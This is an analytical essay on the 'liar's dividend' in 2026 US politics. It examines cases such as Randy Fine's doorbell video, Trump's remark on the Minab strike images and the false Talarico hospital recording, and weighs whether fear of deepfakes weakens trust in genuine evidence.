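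Doubt about a recording can be reasonable, based on how likely the recording is to be fake, or motivated, based on whom it hurts. Rini imagined a tape from late in the 2020 campaign on which Trump seems to collude with Russian intelligence. She does not admire Trump and thought such collusion quite possible, but wrote that she would seriously doubt the tape because so many people had a motive to forge one. This doubt is reasonable, and it went against her own inclinations. If a Trump supporter rejected the tape but accepted an equally obscure clip of his opponent a week later, his doubt would probably be motivated.

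It is hard to tell reasonable doubt from motivated doubt by a single answer. The voters in the bribe example ended up far apart because they started with different opinions of the candidate, and those opinions may have been sensible. Their response to further evidence would reveal more. Someone with a reasonable doubt gives it up when two witnesses and a second camera angle appear, while someone with a motivated doubt finds a new excuse. A politician benefits from both. But people determined to find an excuse would often have found one without AI, so motivated doubt is weaker evidence that AI has changed anything.

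### The case that the fear is overstated

Dismissing real evidence as a deepfake can be seen as a new version of an old excuse, since politicians and officials denied real evidence long before AI could imitate them. In 2018 a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, of sexually harassing her, and released an audio recording. Fukuda said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, because he only ever heard his own voice through his body.

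But Fukuda soon had to resign, as Nixon had. Their cases show that people caught on tape will deny things even without AI to blame, but they don't show that such denials worked. Fukuda's excuse was feeble partly because he offered no good explanation of whose voice it was if not his. A politician in 2026 can say that AI generated the voice. Rini chose these cases to show recordings working as evidence, though, so they may overstate how well recordings worked in the past.

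*Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections* (Sorell, 2022) gives an example that supports sceptics of this effect. In early 2022, a majority of Republicans reportedly still believed, without needing a deepfake, that fraud had compromised the 2020 election, although Republican election officials and Trump-appointed judges had rejected the claim. Sorell argues that people choose news sources that suit their party, so damaging material about their own side often fails to reach them or arrives with an explanation attached. This is a strong argument about committed partisans, because AI can't add much doubt where loyalty already causes it. It is less convincing for voters with weak loyalties, who might have believed a recording before deepfakes and are also the people a campaign most wants to persuade.

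Sorell also points out that many fakes of one candidate would make each fake less believable. That limits how well deepfakes can deceive, but it should also make people doubt genuine recordings. By late October 2026, Texans had seen several synthetic versions of James Talarico. If a genuine, damaging video of him had surfaced then, his supporters would have had a reasonable basis for doubting it.

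Sorell argues, against Rini, that the chance of being recorded doesn't keep most people honest in everyday conversation. He says it mainly affects those who expect somebody to use their words against them, such as celebrities, politicians and people in a dispute. He is probably right, but his objection matters little for elections because candidates are among his exceptions.

The history of photography is another reason for calm. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold portraits of people with ghosts, the New York World asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Newspapers kept doctoring pictures for decades, but press photography later became more trustworthy because photographers and editors began to treat faking as misconduct. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, concludes that trust in recordings has always depended on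 such social norms as well as on the camera. People already cut videos misleadingly, slow them down and post them out of context, so on this account deepfakes make an imperfect practice somewhat worse without destroying it. Atencia-Linares and Artiga, in *Deepfakes shallow epistemic graves*, reach a similar conclusion about Fallis's snake example. They note that signals in nature can stay reliable despite some cheating because other mechanisms keep the system stable, and they think photography and video have such mechanisms too.

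Rini had anticipated the comparison with photographs. She argued that Photoshop did weaken them as evidence, but people coped because they could ask for the video. When a 2019 photograph seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger at a rally, a journalist looked for video to check it. Video has no equally convenient backup. Witnesses, other cameras and the reputation of whoever shot it can help, but they take longer to check, and a politician can dispute each of them.

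Habgood-Coote's argument also depends on somebody enforcing the norms. News organisations can fire a photographer who fakes a picture, but the campaigns that put invented words in their opponents' mouths in 2026 mostly faced little beyond criticism. If trust depends on enforcement, it should remain fairly strong for footage that a newsroom shot itself and weaken more for clips from campaigns, strangers' phones and anonymous accounts.

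Much of the evidence against powerful people comes from outside newsrooms. Sorell cites the model Ambra Battilana Gutierrez's secret audio recording of the film producer Harvey Weinstein, in which he appears to admit to touching her breast. Sorell argues that the poor sound made the recording more convincing, because listeners expect it from a hidden microphone. But a forger can also make the sound worse, which helps hide mistakes. There is often no second recording to confirm a secret one, so easy forgery probably weakens this kind of genuine evidence more than most.

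## Which politicians dismissed recordings as AI?

At 4:55 p.m. on Sunday 16 August 2026, a doorbell camera in Ormond Beach, Florida, filmed a man who looks like Randy Fine on a voter's porch. Fine, the Republican who represents the area in Congress, was campaigning for a primary two days away. In the video, the man rings the bell, waits, then lifts the lid of the mailbox and flips through the envelopes for several seconds before ringing again. He doesn't remove or add anything.

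A resident posted the clip on Facebook, and a former congressional candidate shared it. On the morning of the primary, the celebrity news site TMZ published it too. TMZ's *Rep. Randy Fine Caught Looking Through Homeowner's Mailbox While Campaigning* (2026) reported that Fine's office had confirmed "that it is indeed him in the video". It found no apparent crime, since Fine hadn't removed or tampered with anything. However, *Randy Fine Appears to Look Into Ormond Mailbox While Canvassing* (2026), from the local radio station 93.1 Coast Country, raised the possibility of a federal offence. The station got no reply to its repeated requests for comment.

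Fine won the primary that day with 56.9% of the vote, according to 93.1 Coast Country's *Fine, Jolly Advance to General Election for FL-6 Congressional Seat* (2026). He suggested that the clip might be AI-generated only afterwards, in an interview that TMZ published on 31 August. Goodwin's Washington Post article *The mystery behind an audio clip that helped upend a Senate race* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It might have been an AI video." The Daily Beast's *MAGA Rep Cornered on Creepy Mailbox Video* (2026) reports that he also said in the same exchange that he was "not sure it was even real". When the reporter told him that it didn't look AI-generated, he answered, "I'm not saying it is, I'm saying I don't remember doing that."

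He also disputed the earlier confirmation. He said his office had told TMZ only that the man looked like him, and he questioned how anyone on his staff could know for certain. He said he had knocked on 500 doors, did not remember this one, and could think of no reason to have looked in the mailbox. According to TMZ's *Rep. Randy Fine Refuses to Admit To Video* (2026), he added that dozens of fake videos of him had circulated in the last two weeks of the race, but accepted that this one could be real.

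### How well Fine's explanation holds up

Some of this is believable, since a candidate who visits hundreds of houses may well forget a few seconds on one porch. The dispute over what his office said is also hard for outsiders to settle, because TMZ's first report paraphrased the office's answer. A staff member might have said "that's him" or "that looks like him". But the office did not call the clip a fake in either version, and it had strong reason to do so on the morning of a primary if anyone there thought it was one.

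Fine was also right that somebody had used AI against him. His main primary opponent, the social media personality Dan Bilzerian, posted an AI-generated attack video on the Thursday before the vote, according to Axios' *Tuesday's primary* (2026). Jewish Insider's *Randy Fine’s primary opponent pushes openly antisemitic, pro-Hitler messaging* (2026) reports that the video ran for two and a half minutes. It showed Fine, who is Jewish, with devil's horns and a picture of Israel's prime minister on his clothes, according to Washington Examiner's *Lawmakers condemn Randy Fine’s primary opponent for antisemitic ad in GOP primary* (2026). Politicians of both parties condemned the video.

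That is one AI video, and The Daily Beast identifies no others in its account of the interview, so the claim of dozens remains unconfirmed. Bilzerian's video was also an obvious caricature. It is good evidence that people will use AI to insult Fine, but much weaker evidence that someone would forge dull, realistic footage of him looking at envelopes. A forger trying to ruin him would probably have shown something more damaging, such as him stealing the mail.

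There is no sign that anyone tested the clip. The reports by TMZ and The Daily Beast mention no forensic examination, and neither does Goodwin, although The Washington Post had specialists examine a different recording for the same article. The clip is still very probably genuine, because the time stamp fits Fine's canvassing and the office's response points the same way, even though the people who gave it had an interest in calling the clip fake. Testing the original file from the doorbell company's servers might have settled the matter, but most newsrooms would not consider such a minor video worth the effort.

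### What happened to Fine on 3 November

Fine kept his seat. With 99% of the vote counted, he led his Democratic opponent, Eric Yonce, by 58.95% to 39.93%, according to 93.1 Coast Country's *Randy Fine Holds FL-6 in Congress, Defeating Eric Yonce* (2026). He first won the seat in a 2025 special election, by 56.66% to 42.71%. His lead grew from about 14 points to about 19 in a year when Democrats took control of both the House and the Senate, according to WFMD's *GOP Midterm Results* (2026).

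None of that should be credited to the AI remark. The district has voted Republican for years, and Fine still ran well behind his predecessor, who won it with 66.53% in 2024. Special elections also draw a different set of voters. The mailbox incident in the doorbell video was easy for supporters to overlook, and it gave other voters less reason to dislike Fine than his other controversies, which included comments about Muslims that lost him a county sheriff's endorsement.

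The primary result is even weaker evidence about the effect of the denial, because Fine had already won when he first mentioned AI. Many voters had probably cast their ballots before they could have seen the clip.

The remark may have kept a minor story alive. By late August the footage was two weeks old and Fine had won his nomination, but his answers led TMZ to publish a second article and The Daily Beast to publish its first. Within ten days, a national newspaper was using him as an example of a politician exploiting doubt about AI.

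### Trump and the images from Minab

In July, Donald Trump had brought up AI in connection with a missile strike on a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The strike killed more than 100 children on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. A week later, Trump told reporters that it was "done by Iran", but CBS News' *Trump says he believes bombing of Iranian girls' school* (2026) noted that he cited no evidence.

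Evidence against this soon accumulated. Reporters and researchers using publicly available material found signs that a Tomahawk cruise missile had hit the area around the school, as Tuquero and Ramirez Uribe (2026) explained in *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls’ school*. The United States is the only country fighting in the war that has Tomahawks. In March, Reuters reported that an initial US military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible. But the officials who told Reuters this did not rule out that new evidence would clear the United States, and no independent agency had been able to inspect the site.

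Trump had blamed Iran, but on 24 June he said that it might never be clear who was at fault (Pamuk and Singh, 2026, *Trump says it may never be known who was at fault*). By then the Pentagon had raised the inquiry to a higher level but had not acknowledged any findings. On 13 July, members of Congress called on the Pentagon to publish its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

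Trey Yingst of Fox News put that demand to Trump in an interview the next day. According to the transcript in Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be “AI”* (2026), Yingst mentioned images from the site that showed fragments, apparently from American Tomahawks, and asked whether it was possible that old intelligence or a mistake had led to the strike. "It is," Trump replied, "but it's also possible that those images that you have are AI-generated." He said he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. *Trump Still Won’t Admit the US Is Responsible* (DeCamp, 2026) quotes another part of his answer, in which he said there had been missiles "flying all over the place" and he didn't see how anybody could say "that we shot it".

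Trump thus conceded that the strike might have been an American mistake, then suggested that the images pointing to one might be fake. But the case against the United States did not depend on photographs of fragments. *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children* (Zhang, 2026) lists other evidence that reporters had by mid-July, including video of Tomahawks and the reported findings of the military's own inquiry.

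Later in July, the research group Forensic Architecture published a reconstruction of the attack. Its assistant director of research, Samaneh Moafi, told Democracy Now! that nine strikes began at around 11:20 a.m. and lasted about a minute and a half. The first landed 130 metres from the school, and the fourth hit it ten seconds later. A second wave arrived while families and rescuers were digging children out, and footage of it shows the outline of a Tomahawk. The footage doesn't show which weapon first hit the school, but it would be strange if two countries had bombed the same block within a few hours on the first day of the war.

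In September, Bloomberg published an investigation that drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to Erfan's (2026) summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the Pentagon's investigators attributed the American strike to flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. By this account, AI's role in the Minab strike was in choosing the target.

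It is reasonable to treat the photographs of missile fragments as authentic, because a Tomahawk strike would be expected to leave fragments and Trump gave no reason to think anyone had faked these. Their authenticity is a little less certain than who fired the missiles, since a picture can be fake even when the event it seems to show was real.

### The White House window

Trump had already attributed a video to AI before the midterm campaign began. In early September 2025, footage spread online of somebody dropping a bag from an upper White House window. The press office had explained to a reporter that a contractor was doing routine maintenance while the president was away. When a journalist then asked Trump about the video on 2 September, he said it was "probably AI" and argued that the windows were too heavy and too well sealed for anyone to open.

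Nobody had accused him of anything serious, so he had little to gain from a denial. But he went on to say, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI." He was at least half joking, so the remark doesn't prove he planned to do this. It does show that he understood how the excuse works ten months before he raised AI on Fox News.

### Flat denials, possibilities and lapses of memory

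Trump's false claim of 2024 about Kamala Harris's crowd makes a useful comparison, because he made it without any hedging.

| Date | Speaker | Material | What he said about AI | What his own side had said before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Trump | Photographs of a Harris rally | "She 'A.I.'d' it" | Nothing that confirmed them |
| September 2025 | Trump | Video of a White House window | "probably AI" | The press office had explained it as maintenance |
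| July 2026 | Trump | Images of missile fragments at Minab | "possible" that they were AI-generated | Officials had told Reuters, unnamed, that US forces were likely responsible |
| August 2026 | Fine | Doorbell video | "might have been an AI video" | His office had confirmed it was him, according to TMZ |

Flatly calling real content fake is risky because other people can refute the claim. Thousands of people attended Harris's rally, and many took pictures that showed Trump's claim was false.

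Saying that a recording might be AI is much safer than saying that it is. If somebody later proves the recording genuine, the speaker can reply that he only raised a possibility. Fine retreated to "I'm not saying it is" without waiting for proof. Neither he nor Trump stated in 2026 that the material was AI-generated, so strictly speaking they did not make false claims of fakery. But a politician can still benefit from the liar's dividend by leaving viewers unsure, and he may not need to convince anyone that the recording is fake.

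Saying that he didn't remember was even safer for Fine, because evidence about the video can't refute a statement about his memory. If the doorbell company had authenticated the file the next day, he could have accepted the result and still said he didn't remember.

These weak denials should make listeners suspicious, though. People who appear in a fake can normally say outright that it is one, as Zyon Lewis did about the fabricated accusation against James Talarico. When someone says only that a video of himself might be fake, the most likely reason is that he knows or suspects it is real, unless the event was so trivial that he could have forgotten it.

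Looking into a mailbox may be that trivial, so this argument counts against Fine only a little. Nor does it fully apply to Trump's remark about Minab, because he was not there and could not know from memory what a photograph of the rubble should look like. An ordinary viewer who said that the images might be AI-generated would have been admitting ignorance. But Trump was commander-in-chief of the forces in question and could have asked his military, which had spent months investigating.

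Fine and Trump both added AI to their defence late. Fine raised it two weeks after the doorbell filmed him, when his primary was over and the general election was nine weeks away. Trump raised it four and a half months after the strike, having first blamed Iran and then claimed that nobody could know. People usually worry about a different scenario, in which a damaging recording appears on the eve of an election and the candidate immediately calls it fake. The timing in these two cases fits a fairly unplanned use of the excuse, where a reporter asks an awkward question and the politician gives whatever explanation is available.

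Both men spoke after evidence against them was already public. An immediate denial would have been harder to check, and Fine's office could have made one on 18 August. Instead, it gave TMZ an answer that made his later doubts look absurd. A campaign that wants to exploit uncertainty about a recording has to keep its staff from confirming it first, which a disciplined campaign could easily learn to do.

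The press reported no formal penalty for any of these remarks. The visible consequences for both men were some mockery and a few critical articles. Trump was not on the ballot in 2026. His party lost Congress, but one sentence about photographs from Iran was a tiny part of what voters had to judge him on.

### How common was this in 2026?

Two episodes from 2026 therefore qualify, one involving a candidate and the other a president who was not running. In both, there is good evidence that the material was authentic. Jeremy Moss, a Michigan Democrat, flatly called an audio clip manipulated or fabricated, but his case does not count because the clip's authenticity is still disputed.

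These two episodes don't show how often politicians cast doubt on real evidence in this way. Goodwin wrote in September that politicians were "increasingly" dismissing damaging stories as fake, and gave Fine and Trump as examples. That may well be true, but showing it would require comparable counts from at least two periods. The examples from Trump, one each from 2024, 2025 and 2026, don't show an increase.

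Claire Wardle, a misinformation researcher at Cornell University, went further in the same article. She expected cases like Moss's to come up "in every single congressional district in different ways", which would have meant hundreds of disputes across the 435 districts. Greg Bowen, a Democratic consultant in Michigan, made a more modest claim. He said people now find it easy to dismiss a controversy as fake, but did not say how often this happens.

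To measure how common this response is, researchers would need to know how many politicians faced a damaging, authentic recording and what share of them responded by suggesting it was AI. The 2026 House, Senate and governors' races had roughly 1,000 major-party nominees, but most of them probably never had to explain an embarrassing video. Fine represents 5% of those who did if there were 20, but only 0.5% if there were 200. Collecting more anecdotes about denials can't establish the rate, because it also depends on how many politicians apologised or confirmed the recording was real.

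The reported cases are also a skewed sample, because journalists are most likely to write about denials that are obviously weak. Fine's was especially weak, given what TMZ said his office had told it. A successful denial might leave no trace. For example, a candidate for a state legislature might tell the only local reporter who has a compromising audio clip that it is AI-generated. If the reporter can't prove otherwise and drops the story, the candidate benefits from the liar's dividend without anyone outside the newsroom hearing about it.

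Requiring proof that a recording is authentic makes the undercount of false denials worse. It is the right standard for accusing a politician of dismissing real evidence, but it excludes the cases in which a denial would be most useful. If ten candidates falsely blamed AI for genuine recordings, for example, reporters might drop the story in five cases and run it in four others where nobody could authenticate the recording. A careful researcher would then find only the one remaining case, in which the denial was least effective.

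Some bias in press coverage also makes denials look more common than they are. By the summer of 2026 reporters had read a great deal about the liar's dividend and were looking for examples, so they were more likely to cover a passing remark by a congressman than they would have been a few years earlier. Several outlets then repeated it, which can make one denial look like several. This seems unlikely to outweigh the denials that go unreported, particularly in local races with few journalists, but no one has measured either effect.

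For the same reason, the two cases are very weak evidence of a difference between the parties. Both speakers are Republicans, and one of them is watched so closely that even offhand remarks reach the news. A Democratic county commissioner could have said the same thing about a phone video without anyone outside the county noticing. To compare the parties fairly, a researcher would have to start with a list of authentic, damaging recordings of politicians from both parties, chosen without regard to how the politicians responded, and then look up what each of them said.

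## What part did commentators play?

Commentators sometimes argue about a recording in candidates' place. On Sunday 11 October 2026, the right-wing influencer Nick Sortor posted 47 seconds of a phone call on X. In it, a woman seems to say that a mental health center in Ohio had just discharged James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas. The center said it had never treated him. Talarico said he had never been to Ohio, and his campaign said he had been at home in Austin with the flu. Lead Stories' *What We Know About A Claim That A Recording Proves Texas Senate* (2026), published the same day, includes these replies and a transcript of the clip.

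The rumor about Talarico predated the recording. Talarico said on 30 September that he had the flu, and then stayed out of public view for nine days. Klibanoff (2026), in *How Ken Paxton’s allies ignited an anti-Talarico conspiracy*, described how Paxton, his Republican opponent, used this absence to allege that Talarico was having a mental breakdown. Influencers strung together unrelated events to conclude that Talarico was in treatment in another state.

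The table lists the events in order, in Texas time. The times of the posts on X come from their ID numbers, which encode when each was posted.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September | Talarico says he has the flu and went to an urgent care clinic in Dallas the night before |
| 8 October | Paxton alleges a mental breakdown |
| 9 October | Talarico appears at the Austin City Limits music festival |
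| 10 October, evening | Rhein Amacher makes the phone call, by his own account |
| 11 October, 12:05 p.m. | Sortor posts the 47-second clip |
| 12:38 p.m. | Talarico's spokesman calls the story a lie |
| About 4 p.m. | The conservative Texas site Current Revolt announces that it has the full call |
| 6:47 p.m. | The center says it never treated Talarico |
| 8:21 p.m. | Talarico posts that he has never been to Ohio |
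| 12 October, evening | News outlets report on images from Talarico's home security camera |

The campaign denied the story within 33 minutes, but others had already begun to treat it as settled. That afternoon, Vespa (2026) wrote in *Confirmed*, on the conservative site Townhall, that a mental health facility, not the flu, explained the absence. Margolis (2026) made the same claim on PJ Media in *Bombshell Audio CONFIRMS Talarico's Stay at Mental Health Facility*. Michelle Smith, a senior adviser to Paxton, wrote that a friend had told her a doctor had confirmed it. White House officials and Elon Musk, who owns X, also shared the story, which reached millions of people, according to Klibanoff.

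Some commentators wanted the claim about Talarico to be true before they had any recording. More than two hours before Sortor posted the clip, Stephen Miller, a senior Trump adviser, called on Talarico to release his medical records. Klibanoff compared the affair to a legend about the young Lyndon Johnson, who supposedly wanted to spread an absurd rumor about an opponent just to make the man deny it, a tactic that doesn't require AI.

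### What was the recording?

Amacher, a former Trump campaign staffer, confirmed that the call was his. The full version lasts six minutes and 40 seconds, according to WCBM's *The Full Audio of the Talarico-Ohio Mental Health Center Call* (2026), a Townhall article that the radio station reposted. Amacher gives his name as Tim, says he is Talarico's cousin and wants to send a care package, and reads out a four-digit code. The woman doesn't see Talarico's name, so she goes to check a computer. After a long hold, she reports that nobody of that name is in the building or has left in the past four days. Amacher asks again, and about ten seconds later she says it looks as if he left that evening.

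Sortor's clip starts only when Amacher asks again, so listeners heard her say yes without hearing the two failed searches before it.

Her answer also can't be right. Amacher dated the call to Saturday 10 October, but Talarico was at the festival in Austin, nearly a thousand miles away, on Friday afternoon. Amacher posted that the woman had put the discharge within the previous 24 to 48 hours, and Sortor wrote "earlier this week", but the woman says neither on the recording. These looser dates would have given Talarico time to return to Austin for the festival, which may be why they appealed to people who wanted to believe the story.

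They still conflict with the security camera images. CBS News' *Talarico was at home in Texas during campaign trail absence* reported that images from the campaign appeared to show him at home for the first eight days of October. Political Wire's *Talarico Releases Video Showing He Was Home* (2026) quoted more of the CBS report, which described eight timestamped images, apparently from a camera in his backyard, with the watermark of the security company SimpliSafe. Together, the images and the festival give some sign of him in Austin on every day from 1 to 9 October. The images came from his own campaign, so they are weaker evidence than images from a neutral source would be, but the center's denial supports the same conclusion.

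The story about Talarico was therefore false, but by mid-October nobody had publicly established what the recording was. There are at least three possibilities.

The call may have been real even if the answer was wrong. An employee could have misread another patient's entry or given in to a caller who kept asking, which would fit the hesitation on the tape. The four-digit code is harder to explain, because hospitals use such codes to check that a patient has agreed to let a relative have information, and Talarico can't have had one if he was never a patient. Either the woman on the tape didn't check the code, or she was not a hospital employee following the usual procedure.

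Someone may also have staged the call, with a person playing the employee. Amacher could have known, or he could have been fooled too.

Or the woman's voice may have been synthetic. A forger with a script would probably have left out the failed searches, though, and would not have chosen a discharge date that the previous day's news had already ruled out. These details are much weaker evidence against an AI voice answering live, which could have made the same mistakes as a tired receptionist.

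Phone records from Amacher or the center could have shown whether he reached its switchboard, and the center could have said whether it recognised the voice, but its public statement addressed only whether it had treated Talarico. Nobody has established or refuted the clip's authenticity, so it remains a disputed recording, although the claim Sortor attached to it is false. Even an authentic recording, if the employee was confused, would have been no more reliable than a fake as evidence of where Talarico was.

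### Who called it AI?

Talarico's campaign spokesman, JT Ennis, called the story "a lie designed to promote a pathetic conspiracy theory" and said where Talarico had been, without blaming AI. When PolitiFact asked him in June about AI-made ads that featured Talarico, Ennis correctly said that opponents were "distorting James Talarico's likeness with AI".

Talarico didn't need to explain the voice in October, because the campaign had better evidence. Blaming AI would also have been risky. If a real employee had then come forward, Talarico's opponents could have used that one wrong statement to cast doubt on several true ones. Talarico's reply was much bolder than Randy Fine's remark that he didn't remember looking in a mailbox, because a single photograph of Talarico in Ohio would have refuted Talarico's reply. People rarely make a claim that is so easy to disprove unless they are telling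 the truth or are very reckless.

Some of Talarico's supporters were less careful. In *Republicans Resort To Big Fat Lies*, a left-leaning newsletter post, Michelle Davis (2026) stated as fact that Republicans had created "a fake AI phone call". She based this on a conflict in dates. The woman on the phone said Talarico left that day, but people had seen him in Austin the day before. This is a good reason to reject what the woman said, but it isn't evidence that her voice was AI-generated, because people get dates and names wrong too. If the voice belonged to a real employee, Davis falsely called it fake while defending a candidate who was telling the truth.

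Isaac Saul, who founded the nonpartisan newsletter Tangle, discussed the recording on 15 October in *Was the Talarico Audio AI?* (Saul, 2026). Two days later, in *The James Talarico Scandal That Wasn't* (Saul, 2026), he asked whether the episode had borne out a forecast he made in 2025, that some faked recording would take over the news for a time before 2028. He and his co-hosts considered several theories about who was behind it, including engagement farming (posting whatever draws the most reactions) and a "rope-a-dope" by a campaign (a trap that lets opponents wear themselves out).

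### Did anyone call the evidence for Talarico fake?

The images from his home immediately drew suspicion. Rumpf (2026) reported in *Talarico Campaign Provides Time-Stamped Security Cam Images to NYT* that the campaign had let a New York Times reporter review them. The conservative site Twitchy ran two attacks the next morning. In *NYT*, Just Mindy (2026) complained that readers had to trust the newspaper because they couldn't see the images themselves. The complaint is reasonable for any evidence that only reporters can inspect, though keeping pictures private doesn't make them fake.

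Sam J. (2026) went further in *Faked It BEFORE! Sean Davis TROUNCES the NYT and Their MAGICAL Talarico*, promoting the conservative commentator Sean Davis's attack on the footage. The headline does not mention AI, but anyone who read only the headline would conclude that this video was fake too.

A fake picture then added to the confusion. On 13 October, Lead Stories' *Image Is NOT Real Time-Stamped Surveillance Camera Footage From James Talarico's House* (2026) reported that a picture circulating online as security footage from the house was AI-generated. The finding covered only that picture, not the eight images that CBS described. But a voter who vaguely remembers that fact-checkers exposed "the Talarico camera picture" can easily apply the finding to the wrong image. Someone could deliberately discredit genuine footage this way by releasing a bad imitation and waiting for fact-checkers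 to debunk it.

This is the closest the affair came to commentators dismissing real evidence as fake, but it isn't a proven case. The images are very probably genuine, but CBS said only what they "appear to show", and none of the coverage described a forensic test or a confirmation from SimpliSafe. The headline about Sean Davis also suggests that the footage was faked without explaining how.

### How this differs from the liar's dividend

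The evidence against Talarico was bad and he answered it truthfully, so his case differs from the one Chesney and Citron described. He might even have been right if he had said that the voice was AI. Sortor and the sites that followed him trusted a recording far too much, which is the opposite of the mistake that worries scholars of the liar's dividend.

The reaction to the home footage is more relevant. People who had accused Talarico could keep accusing him by doubting the pictures that cleared him. In the usual examples, a guilty politician escapes blame because nobody believes a recording. Here the same doubt could hurt an innocent politician with a true alibi, because some of the audience already believes that alibis are easy to forge.

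The affair, like the fabricated video of Talarico's supposed former pupil, may also have helped future liars a little, because Texans who followed it learned that a phone recording with a convincing voice and the right name could be worthless as evidence.

### A genuine clip that somebody called fake

Unlike the home footage, a clip from Ohio's race for governor passes the test. In November 2025, Amy Acton, a Democratic candidate, was accused of spreading a fake clip of the Republican Vivek Ramaswamy supporting year-round school. Miller (2025), the managing editor of Lead Stories, found that Ramaswamy really had said year-round school was a good idea, so the claim that the clip was fake was false.

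Lead Stories asked Ramaswamy's campaign about the clip more than once. According to Miller, the campaign neither took responsibility for the remark nor called the clip fake. Anyone who believed the false claim would ignore the clip and think worse of Acton, while Ramaswamy had said nothing that a reporter could disprove. Fine, by contrast, had to cast doubt on his video himself, and reporters could compare his words with those of his office. It is unknown whether Ramaswamy gained anything.

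One case can't show whether such claims were rare or common. Denials by candidates are hard to count, even though candidates are listed on a ballot. Denials by commentators are harder to count because there is no list of commentators, many accounts are anonymous, and their owners can delete embarrassing posts. A researcher could start with clips that fact-checkers have authenticated, collect the most widely seen posts about each one, and count how many called it AI. This would miss clips that fact-checkers never looked at, but it would include anonymous accounts and commentators on both sides. The left-wing streamer Hasan Piker used the disputed audio of Jeremy Moss, so commentators on the right were not alone in being willing to use doubtful recordings.

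### What commentators and candidates risk

A candidate who denies a recording of himself usually knows whether it is real. Commentators have normally only watched the clip, like everyone else, so they are guessing when they say it is AI. Their claim deserves much less weight than a firm denial from the person in the recording, but listeners may well give it more, because a politician has an obvious reason to lie about an embarrassing video and a favourite streamer seems to have none.

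X pays some popular accounts partly based on engagement, so commentators can earn money, as well as followers, from an exciting claim before anyone has checked it. Engagement farming is therefore a plausible explanation for the Talarico story, but nobody has shown that it motivated Sortor or Amacher, who may both have believed what they said.

Paxton risked more because voters could punish him for spreading a false story about an opponent's health. *Republicans' Attempt at a Talarico Takedown Becomes Embarrassing Self Own* (Cohen, 2026) cited a New York Times/Siena survey on 13 October that had him six points behind, and a losing candidate may think that risk worth taking. He can also reduce the risk by leaving the most specific claims to others. Smith posted about what a doctor had told her friend from her own account, and Paxton's campaign did not answer Klibanoff's questions about the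 post.

Commentators have some legal reason to be careful, but mainly when they accuse someone. Raw Story's *MAGA operative's Talarico denial explodes in his face* (2026) reported that Amacher had denied that conservative outlets turned down the hospital story over legal concerns, and that audio then surfaced in which he contradicted himself. If outlets did turn it down, fear of a lawsuit may have kept the story off some sites for a while. That fear would do little to stop the same sites, or politicians, from vaguely calling a genuine recording AI.

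Commentators also hold one another to account, and they did so better than one might expect. Current Revolt, a conservative site, obtained the full call and pointed out the conflicting dates within hours. Townhall, which had told its readers that the story was true, published those problems the same day, though it still insisted that the flu explanation wasn't working. Cohen, a left-wing commentator, wrote that right-wing media spent most of Monday admitting the mistake, even as some Republicans kept pushing the story. Monacelli (2026), in *Ken Paxton's 'October Surprises' Are Pure Disinformation*, also judged that people were rapidly exposing shoddy work by Paxton and the influencers around him.

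These corrections came quickly because the story was easy to check. Talarico had been at a public festival, and a named institution could deny having treated him. A false claim that a genuine clip is AI is often harder to check, particularly if the clip comes from a private meeting with few witnesses.

Tesfaye (2026), in *A viral Talarico hoax drowned out Paxton's corruption story*, argued that the rumor drew coverage away from a report about Paxton's donors. She may be right about the coverage, but proving it would require a count of stories and airtime, and showing that any votes changed would require much more evidence. If she is right, Paxton benefited from two days of talk about Ohio even though the rumor was false.

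## Can a genuine recording be proved genuine?

An audio clip attributed to Jeremy Moss, the Democratic nominee in Michigan's 11th congressional district, is much harder to check than the hospital story about Talarico. The clip lasts 25 seconds, and nobody has said publicly who recorded it, when or where.

The speaker says the entire purpose of his campaign is to ensure continued US support for Israel. He adds that it isn't wrong for American Jews to want to put Israel first, because they have been victims of antisemitism and the United States "is not our homeland". Goodwin found that a user posted the clip in November 2025 on a Reddit forum called TrackAIPAC. A group of the same name, which campaigns against the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, said the forum was an impostor.

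Few people heard the clip until July 2026, when Aisha Farooqi, who was running against Moss in the Democratic primary, posted it on X. Another anti-AIPAC group, the American Independence Project, added captions claiming the speaker called the United States Israel's "pawn". Nobody says this in the clip, but the post drew at least 1.5 million views.

Moss won the primary on 4 August and on 18 August denounced the clip on X as "manipulated and unsourced audio, with things I never did and never would say". According to Jewish Insider's *Michigan Dem nominee Jeremy Moss denounces ‘disinformation’ peddling dual loyalty tropes* (2026), the journalist Ryan Grim posted a quotation from the clip that week, then removed it and acknowledged that he hadn't verified the recording.

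Two days after Moss's denial, a viewer asked the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker how to persuade fellow Jews at synagogue to oppose Zionism. Piker showed his audience a post quoting the clip. He said that if American Jews kept presenting themselves as "singularly invested in Israel", someone would eventually "take action" against them rather than against Israel.

### What the broadcast did to the Senate race

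Piker's remark caused trouble for Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, because Piker had campaigned for him. Dailey (2026), in *El-Sayed says Hasan Piker does not speak for his campaign*, reported that the Republican nominee, Mike Rogers, who had already called Piker El-Sayed's "running mate", demanded that El-Sayed disavow Piker. El-Sayed replied that only he and his spokespeople spoke for the campaign, and that he would rather discuss groceries and healthcare.

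Several House Democrats, including their leader Hakeem Jeffries, also accused Piker of claiming that American Jews were inviting violence against themselves. Piker told Weigel (2026), in *Piker defiant as Democrats turn on him*, that this was a wild misreading, and that he and his critics agreed it was antisemitic to associate every Jewish American with Israel's actions. By then El-Sayed had "no plans" to hold another rally with Piker. Axios' *El-Sayed courts Jewish Democrats but won't dump Piker* (2026) reported that El-Sayed spent the next weekend trying to make amends with the state's Jewish Democrats without breaking with Piker altogether.

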